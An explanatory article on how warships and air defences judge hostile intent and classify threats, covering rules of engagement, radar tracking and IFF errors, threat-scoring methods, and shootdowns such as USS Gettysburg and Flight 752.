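# Judging hostile intent under time pressure in automated military threat classification

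## What hostile intent means and how a contact becomes a target

Military threat classification means deciding what an approaching object is and whether it is about to attack. Crews of warships, air defence batteries and surveillance aircraft do this all day, mostly for objects that turn out to be airliners, fishing boats or friendly helicopters. Computers do much of the work. They keep a record of every object in range and propose an identity for each, and in many systems they also rank the objects by danger or recommend a weapon. The hard cases are objects that may be minutes or seconds from firing but have not yet done anything violent. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard, for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

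A crew in that position works under rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire, against whom and on whose authority. Most of these rules allow the crew to shoot first if it finds "hostile intent", which requires good enough evidence that an attack is coming.

### One aircraft, from first echo to missile

Suppose a warship is sailing in international waters off a tense coast, and its radar picks up an echo 70 nautical miles away.

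Detection comes first, and software does nearly all of it. Waves, rain and birds also return echoes, so the radar's computer discards those below a set strength. It then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed, heading, altitude and assigned identity. After a few sweeps, the display shows an object 70 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 420 knots. At seven nautical miles a minute, it will be overhead in ten minutes. If it carries a missile with a range of 35 nautical miles, the crew has five minutes before the ship is within range.

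The next step is identification, which people and software share. The ship transmits an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio question that friendly and civil aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply does not prove that the aircraft is an enemy. Software compares the track with published air routes and flight plans, and receivers check for signals from the aircraft's own radar. An operator then assigns a label or accepts the one the computer proposes. The rules of engagement determine how much evidence the operator needs. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified model that officers from four countries wrote for training and operations, lists thirteen means of identification, from eyesight to magnetic signature. Drafters can require any number or combination of them, or forbid reliance on a particular source.

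The labels are standard, because ships and aircraft pass tracks to one another and need to mean the same thing by them. NATO (2005) set them out for its members in an agreement called STANAG 1241, since replaced by a newer edition. In plain words:

| Label | What it asserts about the track |
|---|---|
| Unknown | An operator has assessed it and the evidence does not settle what it is |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by origin, characteristics or behaviour, but unconfirmed |
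| Friend | Belongs to one's own or an allied force |
| Neutral | Supports neither side; civil airliners often get this label |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, judging by origin, characteristics or behaviour |
| Hostile | Belongs to an opposing force, or behaves as one |

Labeling a contact "hostile" does not authorize anyone to fire on it. An enemy patrol aircraft may have that label for hours, in plain view, while the rules of engagement forbid attacking it.

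Threat evaluation estimates how dangerous the track is from its capability, apparent intent and position. The result is a threat score, expressed as a number or a rank. Software can compute this score, and experienced officers also form their own. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher summarised studies of US Navy air defence personnel. The personnel drew on 18 cues but typically used 6 to 13 for a given aircraft. They gave the most weight to six: where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an air route, and its radar emissions.

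The commander must then decide whether to wait, gather more information, warn or shoot. Gathering more information often means provoking a reaction. The handbook by Cole and colleagues lists ways to do this: querying or warning the aircraft by radio, signalling with light or noise, firing warning shots, turning the ship to see whether the aircraft adjusts to keep its attack course, and pointing a fire-control radar at it. The handbook also lists radar illumination as a sign of hostile intent, so a crew that tries to learn whether it faces an attack may look to the other pilot as if it is starting one.

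If the order is to fire, software again handles most of the steps, selecting a launcher, computing the intercept and guiding the missile.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer's role using a military model of decision-making, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision-support software has long helped with observing and orienting by turning raw data into a coherent picture, and it can also help with deciding by generating and ranking options. Early systems ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, but newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, for instance to recognise aircraft or vehicles in a live sensor feed.

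### Who can stop the shot

Designers can divide the last two steps between person and machine in three ways. In the most cautious arrangement, a person must approve each shot before the weapon fires (a "human in the loop"). Under supervised automation, the machine classifies or fires by itself unless a person stops it (a "human on the loop"). In the third, no person takes part after someone switches the system on.

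If the operator is distracted, confused or a few seconds late, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that gives the operator only a veto shoots. Navies accept the veto for some weapons because they have little time to respond. A missile flying at 600 knots that comes over the horizon 12 nautical miles away arrives in 72 seconds. Many systems can run in more than one mode, so the same weapon may have a human in the loop at some times and not at others.

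None of these terms describes how much thinking the person does. Wood and colleagues report that a common objection to decision-support systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what contradicts it. An officer with ten seconds and one recommendation on the screen may formally approve the shot without thinking much about it.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

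American crews use the definitions in the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It first appeared in 1994 and, according to Just Security, was last changed in 2005. Commanders derive the orders for particular theatres from it. Parts of it are secret, but the censored copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act includes the core definitions in full.

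Under those rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. It also includes force that directly obstructs the mission or duties of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these, or a threat of force meant to obstruct the mission. Hostile intent therefore has to be inferred before the force is used, whereas a witness could describe a hostile act because it is already happening.

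Cole and colleagues define both terms more narrowly. They define hostile intent as "the threat of an imminent hostile act", which requires both a capability and an intention. Their standard of proof is a reasonable belief, based on the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Their definition leaves out obstruction of the mission, which they cover in a separate group of rules that a force may use only if higher authority has granted them. So if armed boats threatened to push a survey ship off its station without threatening to sink it, an American commander could find hostile intent under the wording of the US definition, while a commander under the model rules would need a specific permission.

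The two texts also differ on what must come before force. Under the American rules, a crew should warn the other side and let it withdraw when time and circumstances permit. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, adds that de-escalation is not a requirement. Cole and colleagues allow force in self-defence only when peaceful alternatives have run out, are unavailable or would not be enough.

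All of this applies when a crew fires because of a contact's conduct. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US units may also attack its members on sight, without waiting for any act or sign of intent. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status". In open war with a declared enemy, a crew therefore mostly needs to know whose aircraft it is looking at, and the harmful errors are misidentifications. During a standoff, on patrol or in a neutral's waters, the crew has to judge intent from behaviour.

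### The quarrel over "imminent"

The Department of Defense rules define "imminent" more loosely than ordinary English, in which an imminent attack is one that is about to happen. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and there is no time limit. Personnel at any level may determine whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces.

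That leaves room for two readings. On the narrower one, an attack is imminent when it will come within moments. On the broader one, which some lawyers defend, it is imminent once waiting any longer would mean losing the last good chance to stop it. With the aircraft at 420 knots, the narrow reading might require the crew to hold fire until the pilot turns on a targeting radar at 35 miles. On the broad reading, the crew could fire earlier, at the distance where its own missile must leave the ship to arrive before the enemy launches. This point is farther out when the attacker's weapon has a longer reach, so the crew has seen less of the aircraft's behaviour by then.

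Civilians have died because soldiers applied the broad reading of hostile intent. Gaston (2017), who contrasts a wide American view of self-defence with narrower European ones, describes Afghan civilians killed because soldiers took their actions as the start of an attack. They had come too close to a checkpoint or convoy, run away when foreign troops approached, or tended irrigation ditches. Gaston also grants that an expansive rule gives soldiers the flexibility to meet critical threats. In a briefing for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School argued that armies could clarify the rule and apply it better without putting their troops' lives at risk. Better training and clearer wording probably can save some civilians without endangering soldiers. But a rule that makes soldiers wait longer would put them at more risk, since some of the cars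 approaching a checkpoint do contain bombs.

There is still pressure to broaden what counts as hostile intent, at least in the United States. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that guidance signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in December 2025 treats unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat and lets commanders act against drones beyond a base's fence line, with no stated distance limit. Bases on American soil follow different rules from forces abroad, and "threat" in those rules is not the same term as "hostile intent". Even so, the guidance can treat a drone with a camera as a threat when it uses no force and may never do so.

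Allies disagree on these points. Cole and colleagues note that some countries use "hostile act" and "hostile intent" only in the rules for accomplishing a mission, not in self-defence. Some countries treat defending one's unit as a right, and others as both a right and a duty. So when two ships in a coalition see the same track labelled "suspect" on a shared display, only one of them may be free to shoot.

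### Object, capability, purpose

Much confusion about automated classification comes from running together what an object is, what it can do, and what its operator means to do.

Sensors give partial evidence of what the object is. Radar gives its position and motion. A valid IFF reply is good evidence of a friend, and the aircraft's own radar emissions may narrow down its type. The type gives limited evidence of capability. Even if a fighter model can carry anti-ship missiles, a radar 40 miles away does not reveal whether this particular aircraft is carrying any.

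No sensor can measure purpose, which exists in the mind of the pilot or drone operator or in the orders the pilot received, so crews and software always infer it from conduct. The signs Cole and colleagues list include aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing to within weapon range and failing to answer queries or warnings. An airliner whose route crosses the ship's position will also come within weapon range. A pilot may fail to answer because the radio is broken or tuned to another frequency, or because the warning was addressed to an "unidentified air contact" and the pilot did not recognise the description. Among the cues that weighed most with the officers in Liebhaber and Feher, only intelligence reports could give direct evidence of purpose. The others were origin, IFF response, altitude, air route and radar emissions, which all concern the object and where it is.

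Under both sets of rules, no list of signs can determine whether a contact has hostile intent. The Department of Defense text on maritime operations tells commanders to use their best judgement and then gives examples of suspicious actions, but nearly all of them are blacked out. One line that is still legible reads only "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when". Outsiders therefore cannot check which movements American crews learn to treat as the start of an attack.

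Once a crew identifies an incoming missile, they know its purpose. Intent is harder to judge for aircraft, boats and drones, which can attack but usually do not.

### Weighing the evidence

Since intent is an inference, it obeys the arithmetic of inference. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, takes its simplest form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

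The prior odds are the odds that a track is an attacker before the new evidence arrives. They come from the base rate, the share of attackers among all the objects a system detects. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an attacker is to produce the evidence than a harmless object is.

In an invented example, one in every 1,000 aircraft that approach a ship is an attacker, so the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 999. An approaching aircraft ignores a radio warning. If 80 per cent of attackers and 4 per cent of harmless aircraft would ignore it, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 4 = 20. The posterior odds are then 20 to 999, roughly 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2 per cent. The silence has multiplied the odds of an attack by 20, but the aircraft is still almost certainly harmless. A second sign multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio must be calculated among aircraft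 that have already ignored the warning. If the same broken radio explains both signs, the second adds little.

A crew acting on such odds can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it judges a harmless or friendly object hostile, and it misses when it judges a real attacker harmless or judges it hostile too late. Liebhaber and Feher pair the Vincennes with the frigate USS Stark, whose crew failed to recognise a threat in May 1987; two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. A commander who demands less evidence before firing will have fewer misses and more false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both, but gathering it takes time, and taking too long also results in a miss.

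## Tracking and identification errors that come before any judgement of intent

Better evidence helps only if it belongs to the right aircraft. A warship's crew sees a symbol with some numbers beside it, which software assembles from radar echoes, coded radio replies and reports from other units. If the software combines the wrong data, or some data never arrives, an officer can weigh the odds correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Faults of this kind contributed to the US cruiser Gettysburg shooting down an American fighter in December 2024. Before Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in January 2020, a launcher's display was wrongly oriented.

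### From echoes to a track

A radar measures an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, and its direction from where the antenna was pointing. One echo gives only a position, so to get a course, the computer has to decide which earlier echo came from the same object.

It does so by prediction. Suppose a radar that turns once every five seconds is following an aircraft at 420 knots. The aircraft covers about 0.58 nautical miles per turn, so the computer marks a point that far ahead of the last position and draws a zone around it, the gate. An echo that falls inside the gate on the next turn joins the track, and the computer corrects its estimate:

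new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each new echo moves the track. The track jumps with every measurement error when K is near 1, and becomes smoother but lags when the aircraft turns if K is near 0. The speed and heading on the display come from the same running estimates, so they lag too.

When no echo falls in the gate, the computer carries the track forward by prediction for a short time, then deletes it. If the radar picks up the aircraft again a minute later, the computer may open a new track with a new number, and what the crew had learned about the aircraft does not carry over unless someone links the two tracks. When two aircraft fly close together, both echoes can fall in both gates and the tracks can swap. If they do, each symbol still moves smoothly across the screen, but the label "friend" is now attached to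 the wrong aircraft.

### Merging what several sensors see

Warships also receive tracks from other ships and from surveillance aircraft, and software has to decide which of these describe the same object. A simple test compares the distance between two reported positions with the error one would expect from the two sensors:

separation = distance apart ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical position errors of each sensor. If the ship's radar is typically off by 0.3 nautical miles and the surveillance aircraft's by 0.4, the combined error is 0.5. Two tracks one nautical mile apart then have a separation of 2. A single aircraft would occasionally produce that value, and so would two aircraft in loose formation. Real systems also compare speed, heading, altitude and recent history, which settles most cases but not all.

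If the software merges two aircraft into one track, an attacker can go unnoticed because it shares a track with a friendly aircraft. If the software keeps two tracks for one aircraft, the crew sees two objects, and perhaps only one is labelled friendly. Both mistakes become more likely when the sensors are not aligned to the same north. At a range of 60 nautical miles, a one-degree error shifts an aircraft's reported position by about one nautical mile. More sweeps do not reduce this error, because it is the same in every sweep.

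The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is meant to reduce these mismatches. Ships and aircraft in the network share radar measurements, not just finished tracks, so they can all build the same picture.

### Attaching an identity

Knowing an aircraft's position does not reveal whose it is. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes cooperative identification, in which the aircraft replies to a query signal, from noncooperative methods, which work without its help. One noncooperative method is to recognise an aircraft by its radar emissions.

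IFF relies on the aircraft to reply. Mode 5, the current American military version, uses encryption so that only friendly units can answer. The reply's direction and delay provide another position report, which software has to match to a radar track. Friendly aircraft also report themselves over Link 16, a military data network. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers of Gettysburg's type, describes the automatic Link 16 messages that give each participant's location and identity. Software has to match those messages to tracks as well.

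Eyer adds that a cruiser's missile system sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and will not fire at a target that replies correctly. This safeguard works only if the cruiser receives the reply.

### How a friend becomes an unknown

How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests a threat depends on how reliably the equipment works. Suppose that replies from friendly jets reach the display 99 per cent of the time and that an enemy missile never replies. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly jet. If a fault blocks one friendly reply in three, this likelihood ratio falls to about 3, but a missing reply looks the same on the screen. A crew that does not know about the fault will overestimate the strength of this evidence by a factor of more than 30.

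*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) describes how an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, killing both crew. American investigators concluded that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for a radar-homing missile, and that the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working.

An IFF reply is stale if it stays on the display after the aircraft has moved on. If the aircraft is flying at 420 knots, a reply that is a minute old appears seven nautical miles behind it, either in empty space or beside another track. Software or an operator can also attach a current reply to the wrong object. Either error can make an enemy look friendly or an airliner look military. Confusion over IFF and track numbers aboard the USS Vincennes contributed to the misidentification of Iran Air Flight 655.

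When a data link fails, friendly aircraft no longer identify themselves through it. Radar may still track them, but without identifying them. Operators can miss the failure because the display also shows no friendly symbols when no friendly aircraft are flying.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigators as finding that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December.

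The ship's identification equipment was in poor condition. Crew members told investigators about stale IFF symbols, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that did not match CEC tracks. Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more failures and resets occurred in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain, although standing orders required every American ship in the group to have fully working IFF. Link 16 also dropped out repeatedly.

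Military logs use Zulu time (Coordinated Universal Time), so the shots were logged late on 21 December, when it was already early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The group launched its first strike on Houthi positions at 18:17 Zulu, minutes after Gettysburg reported losing Link 16. According to Air Force Times, the link stayed down until just after 21:00. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and the group reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it. According to Shukla, the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the planning brief, and these did not include the plan for the defensive fighters.

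By about 23:00 most aircraft were back on the carrier. Two defensive patrols, the tankers and an E-2D radar plane were still in the air, but Gettysburg's watch believed that everyone had landed. This mistake was very harmful, because a crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are flying will assume higher odds of an attack before it has any evidence from a track, and will suspect any fast inbound track of being a missile or drone.

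The watch in the ship's combat information centre had also just changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was faulty and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. Meanwhile, the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar to let the ship's helicopter come in to land, and they restored it only shortly before the shooting. The E-2D overhead also had radar problems.

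In Shukla's chronology, Gettysburg detected two inbound tracks at 23:23. The anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain took the first track for an anti-ship cruise missile. About a minute later, the ship fired an SM-2 missile at it in self-defence, then another at the second track about 40 seconds after that.

The first track was an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. Both ejected and were rescued. The second Super Hornet was five miles behind at 5,000 feet. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths away, about five seconds after its motor burned out.

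So people on the carrier were guiding the first jet in to land while people on the cruiser had it classified as unknown. Eyer wrote in a Station HYPO article, before the Navy released its findings, that a Gettysburg operator had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet, but that the radar then lost it during the helicopter landing, and an operator labelled it a hostile missile when the radar found it again. Eyer also writes that another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that the report got stuck in the computer. These claims rest on unnamed sources. The first is at least consistent with the reduced radar coverage that the investigators confirmed, because a track can easily lose its identity when the computer drops and reopens it.

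At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior intervenes. A quick order could not have saved the first jet. The second launch came 40 seconds after the first, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented it, although controllers can sometimes abort a missile in flight. The delay mattered for a third Super Hornet, which Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on.

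The investigators called the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the IFF software problem, which a Navy officer told reporters at the release was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the surface fleet. The Navy has since been working to repair it. Better-trained people might have caught the mistake, but they would have had to compensate for equipment that kept losing the most useful information about the aircraft.

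Gettysburg's combat system, Aegis, is highly automated, but according to the findings, people identified the target and decided to fire. They did so after software had lost or failed to display evidence that the target was friendly.

### Flight 752, 8 January 2020

At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting a counterattack, it put its air defences on high alert and moved mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but kept the airspace over the city open. At 06:12 a Boeing 737-800 took off from Imam Khomeini International Airport. Less than three minutes later, a launcher of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired on it, and all 176 people aboard died. Iran admitted responsibility after three days of denials.

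In March 2021, Iran's accident investigators issued their final report on Flight 752. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, responded in June with Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). It draws partly on classified intelligence. The Canadian team took most of the timings from Iran's reports and found no reason to question them.

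The launcher was a Russian-made SA-15, a vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and normally has a crew of three or four. At 06:13:56 its operator detected the airliner and began to treat it as a threat. Twenty-three seconds later, by Iran's account, he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message never got through. He waited another 20 seconds, fired, and fired again 30 seconds later.

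The first missile therefore came 43 seconds after he began his analysis. The Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said publicly that the operator had ten seconds to decide, which fits the timeline only if the ten seconds refers to part of that period. The deadline would still have been short if the target had been the cruise missile the operator took it for. At an assumed 500 knots, a cruise missile crosses 12 kilometres, the lower figure for the SA-15's range, in about 47 seconds.

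Iran's investigators attributed the mistake mainly to a misaligned launcher, a finding summarised in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021). The final report put the misalignment at 105 degrees. An interim report in July 2020 had put it at 107 degrees, according to DW.

The airport lay south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of roughly 135 degrees. A 105-degree rotation makes an aircraft from there appear at about 240 degrees, to the south-west, which was the direction of Iraq and of the attack the crew expected. Distance, speed and altitude stay correct, and an approaching aircraft still appears to approach. Because every object on the screen rotates by the same amount, the picture has no visible flaw. An operator can discover the error only by comparing the picture with a source outside the launcher,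 such as another radar, a known air route or a list of departures.

The misalignment does not fully explain the error. The experts Global Affairs Canada consulted pointed out that it would not have hidden the airliner's climb, though they did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude. They also thought the operator might have been watching an assigned sector that seemed to face Iraq, and focused on whatever appeared there.

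IFF may not have helped to identify the airliner. The airliner's transponder was working, but according to the same experts, Russian military IFF can send its queries in a different radio band from the one that airliners answer. The Boeing would not have replied to such a query. The Canadians could not establish whether this launcher had IFF, or whether it was switched on.

Canada and Iran disagree about much of what happened, but both accept that the operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target. The Canadian team found no evidence that anyone planned the shootdown, and none that contradicts Iran's statement that the operator fired without the required approval.

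| Question | Iran's final report | Global Affairs Canada |
|---|---|---|
| How did the misalignment arise? | From human error, when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 | Unproven; so short a move does not usually require realignment |
| Was the radar on before the flight? | It was on standby until 06:07 | It was probably on, given the state of alert |
| Why did the operator get no answer? | His message did not reach the coordination centre | No proof that he called; if the link failed, overload is likelier than jamming |
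| Who was at fault? | Chiefly the operator, through a chain of unforeseen errors | Also his commanders, and those who kept the airspace open |

It matters whether the radar was running or on standby when four airliners left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the alleged move. If it was running, each airliner should have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator should have asked his commanders about them. He and his commanders then had several chances to find the fault. If Iran is right that the radar was on standby, flight 752 was the first departure the operator could have seen after the move, so the earlier flights gave no chance to find the fault.

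Canada argues that a crew on high alert, expecting an American attack at any moment, would not have left the launcher's radar off for over an hour. This is more plausible than Iran's version, but it is inferred from how armed forces normally behave. The launcher's recorders might settle the question, but Iran has not given outsiders access to them. Even if the launcher had been on standby, the crew switched it on near an international airport without making sure that its display pointed the right way.

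Iran's commanders also had information that the operator lacked or did not use. By Iran's account, a military-run coordination centre had to clear each departure and had the airliner's flight data. Flight 752 received permission to start its engines at 05:55, almost 20 minutes before the first missile. It remains unknown whether anyone passed that information to the operator, partly because Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit.

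### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Two incidents from the war between the United States and Iran appear similar, but much less is known about them. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after friendly fire by another U.S. aircraft* (2026). The crews ejected safely, and the American military described the shootdowns as mistaken. It is reasonably clear who fired and what they hit, but not what state the jets' IFF was in, how the Kuwaiti displays labelled the jets, or what part any automatic mode played.

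On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, shortly after Iranian drone and missile threats against ships and American forces. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* quotes a preliminary finding by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting". The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way.

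The Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term covers both an identification error, such as a pilot mistaking the F-16 for an enemy, and a guidance error, such as a missile launched at a drone homing on the F-16 instead, so it does not identify a cause. Misidentification is a reasonable guess in both incidents, since friendly jets were flying amid expected or recent attacks, as they were around Gettysburg. No public evidence connects either incident to automated classification.

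## Scoring a threat from speed, heading and altitude

Once a track has a position, a course and perhaps an identity, threat evaluation turns them into a threat score. In the simplest method, officers and engineers agree in advance which readings count and for how much, and the software applies the same arithmetic to every track. An officer can read and challenge these rules more easily than the patterns a system has learned from data. But a friendly jet coming in to land can produce nearly the same readings as a missile. In March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after their software reported incoming missiles.

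### Turning a track into numbers

Ünver and Gürbüz (2019), in *Threat Evaluation In Air Defense Systems Using Analytic Network Process*, sort the inputs into capability, intent and proximity. Proximity is the easiest to compute, because radar supplies everything the formulas need. Let R be the aircraft's range from a ship, v its speed, and θ the angle between its heading and the straight line to the ship. If the ship moves slowly enough to ignore, then:

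closing speed = v × cos θ

distance at closest point of approach = R × sin θ

time to closest point of approach = R × cos θ ÷ v

The closest point of approach is where the aircraft will be nearest to the ship if it keeps its present course. A jet 30 nautical miles away, flying at 420 knots and heading 5 degrees off the direct line to the ship, has a closing speed of 418 knots and will pass 2.6 nautical miles from the ship in about four and a quarter minutes. Ünver and Gürbüz add the time the jet would need to fly from that point to the ship, 22 seconds in this case, to get what they call the "time before hit".

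All of this assumes a steady speed and heading. Ünver and Gürbüz argue that this is reasonable because aircraft seldom manoeuvre sharply between two radar updates. That supports the assumption over a few seconds, but the prediction here runs four minutes ahead. The effect of a heading error also grows with range. At 30 nautical miles, an error of 10 degrees can move the predicted pass by about five miles. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, suggest a worst-case version in which the software assumes that the pilot will turn towards the asset as tightly as the aircraft can and then fly straight at it at full speed. Pilots gain nothing against this rule by planning a late turn, but it also gives a short time to reach the asset for many aircraft that are only passing by.

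The rate of altitude change is the difference between two altitude readings divided by the time between them. If the readings are ten seconds apart, an error of 200 feet in one of them creates a false climb or descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute. Waiting longer between readings reduces this error but delays detection of a real dive. Distance from an air corridor is the shortest distance from the aircraft to the corridor's centre line, minus half the corridor's width. Its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the computer's route map and the alignment of the radar.

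An IFF reply and a response to a radio warning are categories with no natural unit. Radar can't measure how many knots or miles a missing reply should count for, so someone has to decide.

Ünver and Gürbüz list several signs of intent, including jamming, an active fire-control radar, and more manoeuvring than one would expect of an airliner. Airliners tend to fly straight at a constant speed and height, but one that has just taken off climbs, accelerates and often turns. Measures based on heading and pass distance show only where an aircraft is going, although Roux and van Vuuren describe them as capable of measuring intent.

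### Points and thresholds

A fixed threshold is the crudest way to use these inputs. The lowest level of the system that Roux and van Vuuren propose is a set of yes-or-no flags. The system raises one flag when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone and another when its speed differs from its recent average by more than a set multiple of the standard deviation. Flags show a busy operator where to look, but they cannot rank two flagged aircraft.

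The next level gives each aircraft a number between 0 and 1 for each defended asset. One option is simply cos θ, which is 1 for an aircraft flying straight at the asset and 0 for one crossing at a right angle. Aircraft flying away also get 0. The software then adds up the results, weighting each asset by its priority:

threat score = V₁ × T₁ + V₂ × T₂ + …

T₁ is the aircraft's score against the first asset, V₁ is that asset's priority, and the priorities add up to 1. Suppose a battery defends an airfield with priority 0.7 and a bridge with priority 0.3. An aircraft that scores 0.2 against the airfield and 1.0 against the bridge gets a total of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44. Another that scores 0.7 and 0.5 gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. The aircraft flying straight at the bridge therefore ranks below one heading only roughly towards either target. A commander may want this ranking, but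 should know that the scoring method produces it.

A points system can also mix measurements with categories. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes a training simulation of the air defence team aboard an American cruiser, built with advice from experienced personnel. The simulated officers add up points for an aircraft's course, speed, altitude, radar signals, origin and IFF mode. The threshold for hostile is 600 points when the general threat level is white, the lowest, 500 when it is yellow and 450 when it is red. A contact with 480 points is therefore neutral at white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red, even if its behaviour is the same. The lower threshold makes sense if attacks are more likely at level red, but if the alert is mistaken, the error will affect the classification of every track.

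*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of a Model Simulating the Human Air-Threat Assessment Process* (Ozkan, 2004) lists some of the simulation's point values. A hostile point of origin adds 100, and a signal from a hostile fire-control radar adds 800, enough on its own to pass the highest threshold. That seems right when the signal is real, but a single false reading can also push the score past that threshold.

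Designers usually get the weights for criteria such as speed, heading and altitude from experts. Ünver and Gürbüz use pairwise comparison, in which experts judge the criteria two at a time and software turns their answers into weights. The weights reflect what the experts believe, and real attacks are too rare to test most of those beliefs.

Some systems fire automatically when a contact meets a rule. Calfee and Rowe include a cruiser setting called Auto-Special, for fast anti-ship missiles that appear very close. The ship fires by itself once a contact meets specifications that people entered beforehand, so whoever wrote them made most of the decision to fire, perhaps months earlier.

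### Fuzzy rules and Bayesian networks

With a fixed threshold, a small difference in speed can change the score sharply. If "fast" begins at 450 knots, an aircraft at 449 gets no points and one at 451 gets full points, although the difference is smaller than the radar's error. Fuzzy rules make the score change gradually. A designer might decide that an aircraft is not at all fast at 300 knots and completely fast at 500, with the degree rising linearly in between. A jet at 420 knots is then fast to degree 0.6. If "close" rises from 0 at 40 nautical miles to 1 at 10, the same jet's degree of closeness at 30 nautical miles is 0.33.

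The rules are written like ordinary instructions, such as "if an aircraft is fast and close, the threat is high." A common convention gives a rule the strength of its weakest condition, which here is 0.33. Suppose another rule makes the threat low for any aircraft with a valid IFF reply, and the jet has replied, so this rule has strength 1. If "high" stands for 90 and "low" for 10, the threat score is their average weighted by rule strength, (0.33 × 90 + 1 × 10) ÷ 1.33, or about 30. The score changes smoothly as the jet speeds up or comes nearer.

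The fuzzy systems that Ünver and Gürbüz list include one by Liang, meant to help naval operators in coastal waters. Fuzzy rules suit the way officers talk, but their degrees are not probabilities. A threat score of 30 does not mean a 30 per cent chance of attack, and the method does not tie the score to how often such aircraft attack.

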